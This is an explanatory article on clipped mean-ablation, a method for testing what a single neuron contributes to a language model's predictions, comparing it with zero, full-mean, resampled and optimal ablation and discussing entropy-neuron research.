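# Clipped mean-ablation: testing what a single neuron does in a language model

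## What clipping a neuron to its mean does

Clipped mean-ablation tests what a single neuron does in a language model. An experimenter computes the neuron's average activation over a body of text, then runs the model again and lowers the activation to that average wherever it would be higher. Activations at or below the average stay the same, as do the model's weights, so any change in the predictions comes from removing the neuron's above-average activation. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues introduced and named the method in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), where they used it to study neurons that make a model more or less confident about the next word.

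### From one token to a prediction

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Most large language models are transformers, the standard architecture according to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025).

A transformer is a stack of layers. At each token position it carries a list of numbers called the residual stream, which is the running sum of the layers' outputs so far. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 numbers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which works on one position at a time. A neuron is one entry of the MLP block's hidden layer. Neuron 11.2378 is number 2378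 in layer 11, which is the last layer of GPT-2 Small because the count starts at zero.

The MLP block reads x, a normalised copy of the residual stream. Neuron i multiplies x by its input weights uᵢ, adds a constant cᵢ and passes the result through a fixed curve σ. The outcome is its activation:

aᵢ = σ(uᵢ · x + cᵢ)

GPT-2's activation function is the GeLU, σ(z) = z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The GeLU leaves a large positive z almost unchanged and maps a large negative z to nearly zero. Between these extremes it dips to a minimum of about −0.17, so a neuron's activation has no upper limit but never falls far below zero.

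Each neuron also has a fixed vector of output weights, wᵢ, and the block's output is a sum over neurons:

MLP(x) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + b

The activation sets how much of the neuron's vector w is added to the residual stream. Changing the activation from a to a′ shifts the block's output by (a′ − a)w. For a neuron in the last layer, only two steps remain between that shift and the output scores. Stolfo and colleagues studied only final-layer neurons because changing them affects no later layers.

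One of these steps is the final normalisation. In GPT-2 it is LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean m(x) of the residual stream's entries and divides by their standard deviation:

LN(x) = (x − m(x)) / √(Var(x) + ε) · γ + β

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, while γ and β are a scale and a shift that the model learned in training. Some models, LLaMA2 among them, use RMSNorm, which rescales without subtracting the mean. The unembedding matrix W then turns the normalised vector into one score per vocabulary token, the logit. GPT-2 has 50,257 of them. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities:

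z = W · LN(x), and pₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σᵥ exp(zᵥ)

Clipping experiments track two quantities computed from these probabilities. Entropy measures how spread out they are:

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

It is zero when one token has all the probability. With natural logarithms it reaches about 10.8 when GPT-2 gives every token an equal share. Low entropy means high confidence, though Stolfo and colleagues call entropy a rough proxy, since confidence has no precise definition here. Loss measures how well the prediction turned out:

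L = −log p(the token that came next)

A small invented example shows why experimenters need to measure both entropy and loss. If only three tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the entropy is 0.80. Doubling every logit keeps the tokens in the same order but sharpens the probabilities to about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, which lowers the entropy to 0.35. The loss then falls from 0.36 to 0.10 if the most likely token comes next, but rises from 2.30 to 3.99 if the least likely one does. The change in entropy is the same in both cases, and over a long text the increases and decreases in loss can largely cancel. Something similar happens in GPT-2 Medium. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that holding three "confidence neurons" at their means lowered entropy by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%.

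### Replacing a by min(a, μ)

Write μ for the reference mean, the neuron's average activation over the chosen text. At every token, clipped mean-ablation replaces the activation a by

a′ = min(a, μ)

The table applies this to five invented activations, with μ = 2.0 from some larger body of text.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation a | −0.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 9.0 |
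| Clipped activation a′ | −0.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Change a′ − a | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −7.0 |

An activation of 9 is not far-fetched. Neuron 11.2378 averages roughly that when GPT-2 Small reads a passage for the second time.

The mean μ is both the threshold that determines which tokens are clipped and the value that replaces the activation at those tokens. Clipping lowers the activation a by max(a − μ, 0), so it subtracts exactly that multiple of the neuron's output vector from the residual stream. For a final-layer neuron, the predictions at tokens 1 to 3 are identical with and without clipping, because no attention block comes afterwards to carry the change from one position to another. A nonzero change at a token where the neuron's activation was below its mean would point to a bug in the code. For neurons in earlier layers, predictions at such tokens can change, because later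 attention blocks can pass the effect of a clipped token on to the tokens that follow it.

Clipping also lowers the neuron's average output, because it reduces the high values and leaves the low ones unchanged. In the table, the five activations average 3.12 before clipping and 1.42 after. Full mean-ablation would set all five to 2.0, which would also raise the activations on tokens 1 and 2.

### The causal question

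The test measures what a neuron contributes by firing above its mean. At token 5, it compares the model with the neuron at 9 to the same model with the neuron clipped to its mean of 2, so the neuron is active in both runs. If entropy is lower in the clipped run, the extra 7 units were raising entropy at that token.

A neuron's total contribution can differ greatly from the effect of clipping it to its mean. For example, a neuron whose activation is near 5 on every token adds almost the same vector to the residual stream each time. If later steps depend on that vector, deleting the neuron could do real damage, but clipping would barely change its activation and would show almost no effect.

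Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call an ablation total if the replacement value carries no information about the input, and partial if it may still depend on the input. They require total ablation to measure how well a model could have done without a given component. Setting a neuron to zero or to its mean at every token is total. Clipping is partial by their definition, because activations below μ are unchanged and a value of exactly μ still marks a token where the neuron was at or above its mean. Clipping removes only the information about how far above μ the activation was, so a weak effect is poor evidence that the model could perform well without the neuron.

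Average firing is only one possible baseline. Zero is the simplest alternative, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) says there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a model's components. The paper lists other replacements in use, including values from other inputs and constants chosen to keep the loss low.

### Why watching the neuron is not enough

Recording when a neuron fires is easier than intervening on it, but the record can mislead us about what the neuron does. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes neurons in the late layers of GPT-2 models whose output weights lower the scores of a related group of tokens, such as years. These suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token does belong to the group. Someone who looked only at when such a neuron fires would conclude that it predicts years, although it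 makes them less likely.

The same property of the text that raises the neuron's activation also drives many other parts of the model that affect the prediction, so a record of activations and outputs cannot separate the neuron's effect from theirs. For example, neuron 11.2378 fires strongly on repeated text, where GPT-2 Small is very confident, but clipping the neuron makes the model even more confident.

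Automated methods have the same problem. Many of them collect the inputs that activate a feature (a neuron, or a direction in the model's internal space) most strongly and have a language model describe what those inputs share. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) tested such descriptions by artificially stimulating the features, and found that the descriptions fail to capture how the features affect the output. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) relies on interventions to distinguish the concepts a model encodes from those it uses.

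*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) compares the two approaches on single entries of attention-head outputs. Without altering the model, the researchers sorted each entry's values into eight bins and computed how much information the bin gives about whether a prompt concerns networks. They also set each entry to zero and measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer. The two measures can rank entries differently, because an entry can track the topic closely without the model's answer depending on it.

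We observe the neuron's activations to compute their mean, μ, and to find the tokens where the activation exceeds μ. Clipping changes the activation only at those tokens. To find out whether the excess affects the output, we have to clip it.

### Origin in the study of entropy neurons

Clipped mean-ablation came out of research on entropy neurons, which are final-layer neurons that change a model's confidence mainly through the final normalisation and hardly affect the ranking of candidate tokens.

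Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, noticed neurons of this kind while browsing diagrams of information flow in GPT-2. On 100 factual prompts, each of the last six layers of GPT-2 Medium had at least one neuron that was almost always on, ranking among the 100 most active of the layer's 4,096 neurons more than 85% of the time. These neurons had exceptionally large output weights, but translating those weights into token probabilities gave a distribution closer to uniform than for typical neurons, which suggested that they had little influence on which token the model predicts. Katz and Belinkov called them "regularization neurons" and guessed that they might add a kind of constant bias to the residual stream, but made no interventions to test this.

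Gurnee and colleagues independently found such neurons and named them entropy neurons. They were puzzled by neuron 23.945 in a retrained copy of GPT-2 Medium. It had the 15th-largest weight norm in the model, and because training penalises large weights, a neuron that keeps them is presumably useful. But it also affected the logits more evenly than any other neuron, and adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. To find out what the neuron did, they fixed its activation at a series of larger values and compared the results with those for 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Raising its activation increased entropy sharply but hardly changed the rank of the correct token. They compared this to raising the temperature, which flattens the probabilities by dividing all logits by a larger constant. Neuron 22.2882, one layer earlier, has output weights pointing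 almost the opposite way, and raising its activation lowered entropy.

This experiment showed what the neuron can do when someone raises its activation. Gurnee and colleagues cautioned that fixing activations does not show that the model uses these neurons as a general uncertainty mechanism on ordinary text. They had also seen cases where a higher activation reduced entropy.

Stolfo and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024) studied what entropy neurons do at the activations they actually reach on normal inputs. Clipping suits this question because it starts from an activation the model produced on real text and moves it only as far as the neuron's mean, so it never forces the neuron to an unusually high value. They define "clipping" in a footnote and contrast it with mean ablation, which sets the activation to the mean whatever its original value. Elsewhere they call the same operation "clip mean-ablation"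 and "clipped mean ablation".

The paper uses clipping on neuron 11.2378, for both web text and repeated passages, on the strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B, and on several token frequency neurons in Pythia 410M. Token frequency neurons move the output towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens. Other measurements, such as how much of a neuron's effect passes through the final normalisation, use full mean-ablation, so it is worth checking which method produced a number before quoting it.

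Later work on entropy neurons has not always used clipping. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) studied these neurons in models of up to 8 billion parameters, using prompts that contradict what a model learned in training, such as a false statement about a country's capital. They set each neuron to its average activation over those prompts at every token, and some answers switched to the false statement. This method replaces activations both above and below the average, so the switches cannot be attributed to high activations alone.

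## Clipped, full mean, zero and resampled replacement compared

An ablation must replace the neuron's activation with some number because, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) notes, a transformer has no null value for a component's output. Most experimenters use zero, the neuron's mean, or a value from another input. Clipping is less common and, unlike these methods, leaves part of the neuron's behaviour intact.

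### Four replacements on ten tokens

Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 at eight tokens of a text and 5 at the other two, so its mean is μ = 1. The four replacements change these activations as follows.

| Replacement | New activation a′ | Change at the eight quiet tokens | Change at the two firing tokens | Average activation afterwards | Mean squared shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablation | 0 | 0 | −5 | 0 | 5 |
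| Full mean-ablation | μ | +1 | −4 | 1 | 4 |
| Clipped mean-ablation | min(a, μ) | 0 | −4 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| Resample-ablation | ã, the neuron's value on another input | +5 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0 | −5 with probability 0.8, otherwise 0 | 1 (expected) | 8 (expected) |

Zero-ablation removes the neuron's whole contribution to the residual stream, a·w, at every token, so it compares the model with one that lacks the neuron. In this example it changes only the two tokens where the neuron fires, because the activation is already zero at the others.

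Full mean-ablation removes everything about the activation that depends on the text, but keeps the average contribution μw. Fixing the neuron at μ gives the same predictions as removing it and adding μw to the MLP block's constant vector b. The drawback is that the activation changes on all ten tokens. On the eight quiet tokens it rises to 1, a value the neuron never took in this text.

Clipping sets the neuron's activation to μ on the two firing tokens, as full mean-ablation does, and leaves it unchanged on the other eight. It therefore removes only the amount by which the activation exceeds μ.

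Resample-ablation keeps the neuron's usual values at their usual rates but breaks their link to the text. If we draw each new value independently from the ten original ones, then on average the neuron stops firing on 1.6 of the tokens where it originally fired and starts firing on 1.6 of the tokens where it didn't. The method therefore compares the original model with one whose neuron reacts to some other text. A single draw can be misleading, so the experimenter has to repeat the draw and average the results.

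### How far each replacement moves the activation

The last column of the table measures the size of the disturbance. Each method adds the vector (a′ − a)w to the residual stream, which has squared length (a′ − a)²‖w‖². For a given neuron, ‖w‖² is the same for all four methods, so the mean squared shift in activation is enough to compare them.

Write E for the average over tokens and σ² = E[(a − μ)²] for the variance of the activation, which is (8 × 1 + 2 × 16)/10 = 4 in the example. For any constant replacement c,

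E[(c − a)²] = σ² + (μ − c)²

The mean squared change in the neuron's activation is smallest when the replacement value c equals the mean μ, where it is σ². Setting c = 0 gives σ² + μ² = 5. On this measure, zero-ablation therefore changes the activation more than full mean-ablation does, unless the mean is zero.

Independent resampling doubles the variance. The drawn value ã has the same mean and the same average square as a, and independence makes the average of their product μ², so

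E[(ã − a)²] = E[ã²] − 2μ² + E[a²] = 2σ²

which is 8 in the example. Researchers often take the replacement from a closely matched prompt instead, for instance one with a single name changed. The two values then have some correlation r, and the shift shrinks to 2σ²(1 − r).

For clipping, we can split the variance into the part that comes from activations above the mean and the part that comes from those below:

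σ² = E[max(a − μ, 0)²] + E[max(μ − a, 0)²]

In the example, this is 4 = 3.2 + 0.8. Clipping causes only the 3.2, so its shift is never larger than the shift from full mean-ablation, and so never larger than the shift from replacing the activation with any constant.

Clipping does change the neuron's average, though, while full mean-ablation leaves it at μ. Deviations from a mean sum to zero, so the total excess above μ equals the total shortfall below it, and each is half of the total absolute deviation. Clipping removes the excess, which lowers the average activation by

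E[max(a − μ, 0)] = ½ E|a − μ|

The mean absolute deviation in the example is (8 × 1 + 2 × 4)/10 = 1.6, and the average falls by 0.8, from 1 to 0.2. All these identities require μ to be the average over the same tokens that the experimenter ablates. A mean from a different text changes the numbers.

Averaging signed changes over a text can hide a neuron's effect under full mean-ablation, because activations above and below the mean balance out. Suppose a neuron raises entropy by k for each unit of activation, at every token. Full mean-ablation would lower entropy by 4k at the two firing tokens and raise it by k at the eight quiet ones, so the average change would be zero even though the neuron controls entropy. Clipping the same neuron would give an average change of −0.8k. Real responses are not this linear, but partial cancellation is a risk whenever a signed average comes from full mean-ablation.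 Stolfo and colleagues avoid it in their full mean-ablation experiments by averaging the absolute change in loss. However, an absolute average also includes changes at tokens where the neuron was quiet, which is a drawback when the question is about firing. In the linear example, the average absolute change in entropy would be 1.6k, and half of it would come from quiet tokens.

### Neurons that fire on few tokens

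The ten-token neuron follows a common pattern, staying near a resting value on most tokens and firing strongly on a few. If a neuron fires at height h on a fraction p of the tokens and stays at 0 on the rest, its mean is μ = ph. Clipping then produces a share 1 − p of full mean-ablation's squared shift while changing only a fraction p of the tokens. This share is 80% when p = 0.2, as in the table, and 99% when the neuron fires on one token in a hundred.

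The mean of such a neuron is also close to its resting value. If the neuron fires at 1% of tokens (p = 0.01), clipping lowers its activation there from h to h/100, which nearly switches it off. Full mean-ablation does the same at those tokens, but also raises the activation by h/100 at the other 99%. These increases are small but numerous, and they are unrelated to what happens when the neuron fires.

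MLP neurons with the GeLU activation function can have this shape because their activation cannot fall far below zero, so any large departure from rest must be upward. Other units are more symmetric. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) plotted the values of individual entries inside attention blocks and found that most follow a roughly Gaussian or double-exponential distribution around zero. Clipping such a unit at its mean would remove the upper half of its activity and leave an equally large lower half, and there is no particular reason to remove one half rather than the other.

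The same caution applies to some newer MLP blocks, such as those in the Llama and Mistral models, which multiply the output of the activation function by a second number computed from the input. The product can be strongly negative, so a neuron may affect the model's output by falling far below its mean, and clipping leaves those activations unchanged. Plotting a histogram of the neuron's activations before choosing a replacement is useful because it shows the neuron's usual value and the direction in which it departs from that value.

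### Why zero need not be neutral

Zero-ablation's squared shift includes an extra term, μ², that is unrelated to how the neuron responds to the text. If the neuron from the earlier example, which stays near 5, alternates between 4.9 and 5.1, its variance is 0.01. Full mean-ablation therefore barely changes it, while zero-ablation causes a squared shift of 25.01. Almost all of that shift comes from removing the constant 5w, so if the predictions get much worse, we learn very little about what the small variation does.

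Pochinkov and colleagues use a simple working model in which a neuron has a default activation, typically zero, when the input contains nothing relevant to it, and departs from that default in proportion to the features it detects. On this account, ablation removes the information the neuron was providing. It also pushes the language model into an unusual state, which does more damage the further the replacement value is from the default. Most of the units they examined have a default of zero, but a minority do not. For example, the activations of one unit in RoBERTa, a model that fills in masked words, have a distribution with two peaks, neither at zero.

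Li and Janson make a similar distinction between deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes what the component conveyed about the input. Spoofing inserts something false, so that the model treats the input as a different one or receives a combination of signals that never occurred in training. In the ten-token example, resampling a 5 into a quiet token is spoofing, because the later computation gets a signal that normally accompanies a feature that is absent. Raising a quiet token to 1 is a weaker form of spoofing. Clipping avoids both of these changes, although it can still set a firing token to an intermediate value that the neuron rarely or never takes.

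Replacing with zero can also make an ablation look less harmful than it should. *Through the Looking Glass* tested circuits, small sets of components that supposedly produce a given prediction, by keeping only the circuit and replacing everything else. The original prediction survived in 33% of cases with zero replacement and in 3% with resampled replacement. According to the paper, most of what a model writes at a position lowers the score of the token it ends up predicting. Zeroing everything outside the circuit removes that effect, so the predicted token's score can exceed its score in the intact model.

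In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) ablated growing numbers of units in image classifiers. Setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean, so they used zero from then on. Their networks used the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for every negative input. Zero was therefore probably a very common value for these units and the mean a rare one, which may explain the result, though the paper does not test this. The mean did more damage even though it is the constant with the smallest squared shift, so the arithmetic above does not reliably predict which replacement does less damage.

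### How much the choice has changed results

The closest match between zero-ablation and mean-ablation comes from *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025), which tested seven language models on 67 grammatical phenomena, such as agreement between subject and verb. For each phenomenon, the researchers ablated the 1% of residual-stream entries that differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, then measured how much less often the model preferred the grammatical sentence. The correlation between the accuracy drops under zero-ablation and those under mean-ablation was between 0.988 and 0.999 in five models, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT2-XL.

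The five high correlations are weak evidence that the choice of method does not matter. The mean activations in those models were about 0.0001 or less, so the two methods inserted practically the same number. GPT-2's means are often far from zero, and the two methods disagreed about which phenomena were most impaired in that model. The paper describes the replacement as a single mean over all units in all layers, whereas a neuron study would normally use each neuron's own mean. This may have added to the disagreement in GPT-2.

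Zero-ablation and mean-ablation also differ in how clearly they separate the selected entries from random ones. Averaged across all models and phenomena, ablating the selected entries lowered accuracy by similar amounts, 7.61 percentage points under zero-ablation and 7.88 under mean-ablation. Ablating randomly chosen entries lowered it by 1.68 points under zero-ablation and 5.82 under mean-ablation. The margin over random entries, which is the evidence that the selected ones are special, was therefore about 5.9 points under zero-ablation but only about 2.1 under mean-ablation.

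*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares zero and mean replacement on MLP neurons, rather than residual-stream entries, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers used two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP, to find the neurons that matter for each of six tasks, such as addition and multiple-choice science questions. They ablated these sets of neurons once with zeros and once with each neuron's mean at that token position, taken over altered versions of the prompts. For neurons that belonged to the circuit in at least half of a task's examples, the accuracy drops under the two replacements had a correlation of 0.86 with one attribution method and 0.80 with the other. For the smaller sets that recurred in at least 75% or 85% of examples, the correlations were between 0.91 and 0.98.

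That paper's overall conclusions were the same under zero-ablation and mean-ablation, but some of the numbers changed considerably. One of its measures is the specificity gap, which is the accuracy a task loses when its own neurons are ablated minus the accuracy it loses when other tasks' neurons are ablated. In Llama-3.2-3B with EAP-IG, the gap was 19.9 points under zero-ablation and 32.2 under mean-ablation. With RelP, the same model's neurons looked less necessary under mean-ablation, with a score of 0.39 compared with 0.48 under zero-ablation. Rankings from either method therefore deserve some confidence, but effect sizes from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same replacement.

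Smaller checks on other components mostly agree with this. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating the five attention heads most important for school mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the score on those problems by 40.6 points with zero replacement and 36.3 with mean replacement. The standard deviations were 6.8 and 5.9, so the difference is well within the noise. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the 0.1% of neurons most responsible for performance in each of several domains in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. With zero, mean and counterfactual replacement, ablating a domain's own neurons lowered its accuracy more than ablating other domains' neurons did. Counterfactual replacement, which inserts values from a prompt with a different answer, did the most damage. The paper attributes this to the inserted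 values being actively misleading, an effect Li and Janson call spoofing.

The choice of replacement can also change the conclusion. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether a circuit extracted from one band of inputs works better on that band than circuits extracted from other bands. Resampling showed a small advantage that was statistically significant in every model (p ≤ 0.028). The advantage vanished under zero-ablation and was not significant in any model under mean-ablation (p-values from 0.09 to 0.21). The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations and did not reflect real specialisation.

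*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared mean-ablation with zero-ablation on neurons in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Mean-ablation gave consistently larger variance across models, and the researchers used zero-ablation for the rest of their experiments.

### Other constants: the peak and the optimum

If a neuron has a resting value, we could replace its activations with that value. Pochinkov and colleagues call this peak ablation. They sort a neuron's activations into narrow bins of width ε, find the bin with the most activations, and replace every activation with that bin's midpoint. For the ten-token neuron, the peak is 0 or within half a bin of it, so peak ablation would act almost exactly like zero-ablation. The two methods differ for neurons whose resting value is not close to 0.

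To test the proposal, they ablated randomly chosen attention entries in four models, 10% more at a time, and recorded accuracy. Mistral 7B predicts the next token correctly 60.1% of the time when intact. With half of its attention entries ablated, accuracy was 51.3% with the peak, 49.7% with the mean and 48.0% with zero. Resampling was far worse, at 17.9% to 27.0%, depending on whether the values came from random characters, random tokens or text generated by another model. The generated text gave the worst result, so strange inputs alone do not explain the damage. In a vision model, peak, mean and zero did not differ significantly. In RoBERTa the order reversed at 90% ablation, where accuracy was 11.2% with zero and 6.4% with the peak. The advantage of the peak is therefore small and depends on the model. They left out MLP neurons because their activation function makes the analysis harder.

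In an appendix, Tighidet and colleagues repeat their mean-ablation test of entropy neurons on contradictory prompts, replacing the mean with the median, the mode, or a value three standard deviations above or below the mean. They limit the last two values to the range each neuron reached. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the source of the model's answer changed, for instance from its training to the prompt. The number in brackets is that result's percentile among the results for 100 random sets of the same number of other neurons.

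| Replacement value | GPT-2 | Pythia-1.4B | Phi-1.5 | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.3 (98) | 0.1 (92.5) | 1.0 (99) | 0.5 (91) | 0.5 (99) |
| Median | 0.2 (99) | 0.1 (74.5) | 1.1 (99) | 0.5 (92) | 0.1 (84) |
| Mode | 93.8 (100) | 0.1 (68.5) | 1.3 (98) | 0.5 (87) | 0.1 (60.5) |
| Mean − 3 standard deviations | 0.5 (100) | 0.1 (96.5) | 1.2 (99) | 11.1 (99) | 0.9 (87) |
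| Mean + 3 standard deviations | 7.8 (99) | 1.5 (100) | 1.0 (95) | 2.3 (84) | 99.5 (99) |

In Phi-1.5, the measured effect is nearly the same whichever constant replaces the neurons' activations. In Llama-3-8B, ablating about ten neurons affects between 0.1% and 99.5% of prompts, depending on the constant. Extreme constants force the neurons far from their usual activations, but even central values give different results for how much the neurons stand out from random sets. Llama's entropy neurons are at the 99th percentile of the random sets when fixed at the mean, but at an unremarkable 60th when fixed at the mode.

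The most puzzling result is for GPT-2, where replacing activations with their mode changed almost every answer. The mode should be the safest replacement if neurons have a resting value, and Tighidet and colleagues do not explain the jump. Their estimate of the mode may have been poor. Activations are continuous and rarely repeat exactly, so the estimate depends on how one groups them, and a bad grouping can pick out an odd value. Researchers should check an estimated mode against a histogram before using it.

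Li and Janson take a more principled route and choose the constant that does the least harm. Their optimal ablation replaces the activation with

a* = the value c that minimises g(c)

where g(c) is the average loss of the ablated model, measured against the intact model's own predictions, when the component is set to c at every input. They find a* by gradient descent, starting from the mean. For a single neuron, c is one number, and trying a grid of values would also work.

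They prove that no total ablation can have a lower average loss than the best constant. If a method draws its replacement at random, independently of the input, its average loss is the average of g over the values it draws, which cannot be lower than the minimum of g. The best constant deletes just as much information as zero, mean or resampled replacement, so any extra loss under those methods comes from spoofing.

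Li and Janson found that the extra loss was large for the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small, on sentences that mention two people and stop where one of their names should come next. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero-ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean-ablation. By this measure, the replacement value accounted for about two thirds of a typical component's apparent importance under mean-ablation, and almost nine tenths under zero-ablation. These figures are for whole heads and blocks, and single neurons may behave differently.

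The proof does not cover clipping, which is only a partial ablation. Clipping can harm the model less than the best constant does, because a clipped neuron still carries information at tokens below its mean. The same happens with squared shift in the ten-token example, where clipping scores 3.2 and no constant can score below 4. A low loss after clipping is therefore not evidence that μ was a good choice of value. Clipping and optimal ablation also differ in both the value they insert and the tokens they change, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of either difference.

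### Clipping against full mean-ablation on the same neurons

No published study appears to compare clipping with full mean-ablation side by side on the same neurons. Stolfo and colleagues came closest, but their results don't isolate the effect of the replacement. In GPT-2 Small, they applied both methods to neuron 11.2378 and the other entropy neurons, but changed the measure or the text at the same time. They averaged the absolute change in loss over 25,600 tokens of C4, a large collection of web text, for full mean-ablation, but plotted signed changes in loss at individual C4 tokens and tracked entropy through passages that repeat for clipping. In LLaMA2 7B, they used full mean-ablation on 4,000 tokens to compare how much each final-layer neuron affects entropy with how often it changes the top prediction, then clipped only the strongest entropy neuron.

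For final-layer neurons, the missing comparison would take almost no extra computation. Both methods set activations above the mean μ to μ, and no later attention block can carry a change from one token to another. The two methods therefore give identical predictions at those tokens and can differ only at tokens below the mean, where full mean-ablation raises the activation and clipped mean-ablation leaves it unchanged. An experimenter who has saved the original activations and the change full mean-ablation causes at each token can get the clipped result without running the model again, by keeping the changes at tokens where a > μ and setting the rest to zero. This requires signed changes for individual tokens, because the usual summary for full mean-ablation, an average of absolute changes over the whole text, cannot be split this way afterwards.

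## Choosing the reference mean and running the test

Every clipping experiment needs a text over which to compute μ, the neuron's mean activation. The choice of text matters more for clipping than for full mean-ablation, because in clipping μ determines on which tokens the activation changes as well as by how much.

### The two roles of μ

The activations in the first example were −0.1, 1.2, 2.0, 3.5 and 9.0. Three reference texts might give means of 1, 2 and 4.

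| μ | Tokens clipped | Decrease at each clipped token | Average decrease, clipped tokens | Average decrease, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4 of 5 | 0.2, 1.0, 2.5, 8.0 | 2.93 | 2.34 |
| 2.0 | 2 of 5 | 1.5, 7.0 | 4.25 | 1.70 |
| 4.0 | 1 of 5 | 5.0 | 5.00 | 1.00 |

Raising μ from 1 to 4 more than halves the overall disturbance. But the average decrease at clipped tokens goes up, because only the strongest firing is still above the threshold. Reporting only the clipped tokens would therefore make the mildest of these three interventions look like the strongest.

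If μ rises by a small amount δ, the activation falls by δ less at each clipped token and stays unchanged at the others. The average decrease over all tokens therefore shrinks by about δ times the share of tokens clipped, so an error in μ matters most for a neuron that is often above its mean. For a neuron that fires at 10 on one token in a hundred and is otherwise near 0, doubling μ from 0.1 to 0.2 only changes the decrease at the firing tokens from 9.9 to 9.8. The share of tokens clipped can still change a lot, because small fluctuations near 0 may fall on either side of μ.

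Clipping uses the reference mean μ both as the threshold above which activations are replaced and as the value that replaces them, so an activation just above μ barely changes. We can separate these roles by replacing activations above a threshold t with a separately chosen value r. If two reference texts lead to different conclusions, holding t fixed while varying r shows whether the difference comes from which tokens are changed or how far their activations move.

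### What each reference text makes the result mean

Published work on entropy neurons has used four kinds of reference text.

| Reference text | Example | What clipping to this mean removes |
|---|---|---|
| General web text | Stolfo and colleagues, C4 | Firing above the neuron's usual level |
| First occurrence of a passage that then repeats | Stolfo and colleagues, artificial repeats | Firing above the level for the same words before they repeat |
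| "Random text" | Stolfo and colleagues, natural repeats | Firing above the level for unrelated text |
| The task's own prompts | Tighidet and colleagues, with full mean-ablation | Only firing above what is normal for the task |

General web text is the natural default for the reference mean when testing what a neuron's strong firing does in ordinary use. Stolfo and colleagues used 100 C4 sequences of 256 tokens each for their full mean-ablation measurements in GPT-2 Small. A mean over web text combines many situations, so you can't tell from an effect which property of the text made the neuron fire.

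For a repeated passage, the neuron's mean activation over the first occurrence is a more specific baseline. Stolfo and colleagues took 100 tokens from C4, duplicated them to make a 200-token input, and clipped the neuron during the second half to its mean from the first half. Both halves contain the same words, so differences in vocabulary cannot explain the excess activation in the second half. But the second half comes later in the input, and a neuron might fire more simply because the model has more context. In another experiment, they replaced the first 100 tokens with an unrelated passage and kept the last 100. A mean from the second half of those inputs would match both the words and their positions, leaving repetition as the main difference.

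For repeats that occur naturally in C4, Stolfo and colleagues clipped to the neuron's activation on "random text". This could mean randomly chosen passages, which would give roughly the neuron's mean on web text, or strings of random tokens, which are not language. Anyone reproducing the experiment should check which one the released code uses.

A mean from the task's own prompts includes the firing that the task causes, so clipping to it can barely change the neuron's response to the task, even if that response is strong. Suppose a neuron has activations of 8, 9, 9 and 10 on four task tokens and averages 2 on web text. Clipping to the web mean lowers the four activations by 7 on average. Clipping to the task mean of 9 lowers only the 10, by 1, which is an average of 0.25 across the four tokens.

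The choice of reference mean can make a large difference for a neuron such as 11.2378, which averages about 9 during the second occurrence of a passage. Disabling the attention head that contributes most to this response lowers the average to roughly 4, and disabling two more heads brings it close to its first-occurrence level, which is therefore probably below 4. If so, clipping to the first-occurrence mean would remove at least 5 units on average. Clipping to the second-occurrence mean would remove only the peaks above 9 and leave the whole rise in place.

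Tighidet and colleagues computed their means over prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". Every prompt encourages the model to copy the false answer, so if a neuron responds to repetition equally in all of them, its mean includes part of that response and the ablation leaves that part intact. This may help explain why mean replacement changed the source of the answer on only 0.1% to 1.0% of prompts. Their results don't show whether it does, because all the other replacement values they tried came from the same prompts.

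Mean-ablation deletes information that varies across the reference texts and preserves information that is constant across them (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*). This can be an advantage. In one of the paper's examples, the model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the correct answer is "Mary". The reference sentences have the same form but mention three different people, so no name repeats. Their mean preserves the information that a name should come next and removes the information about which name. A researcher who also wants to study how the model knows that a name should come next needs a different baseline.

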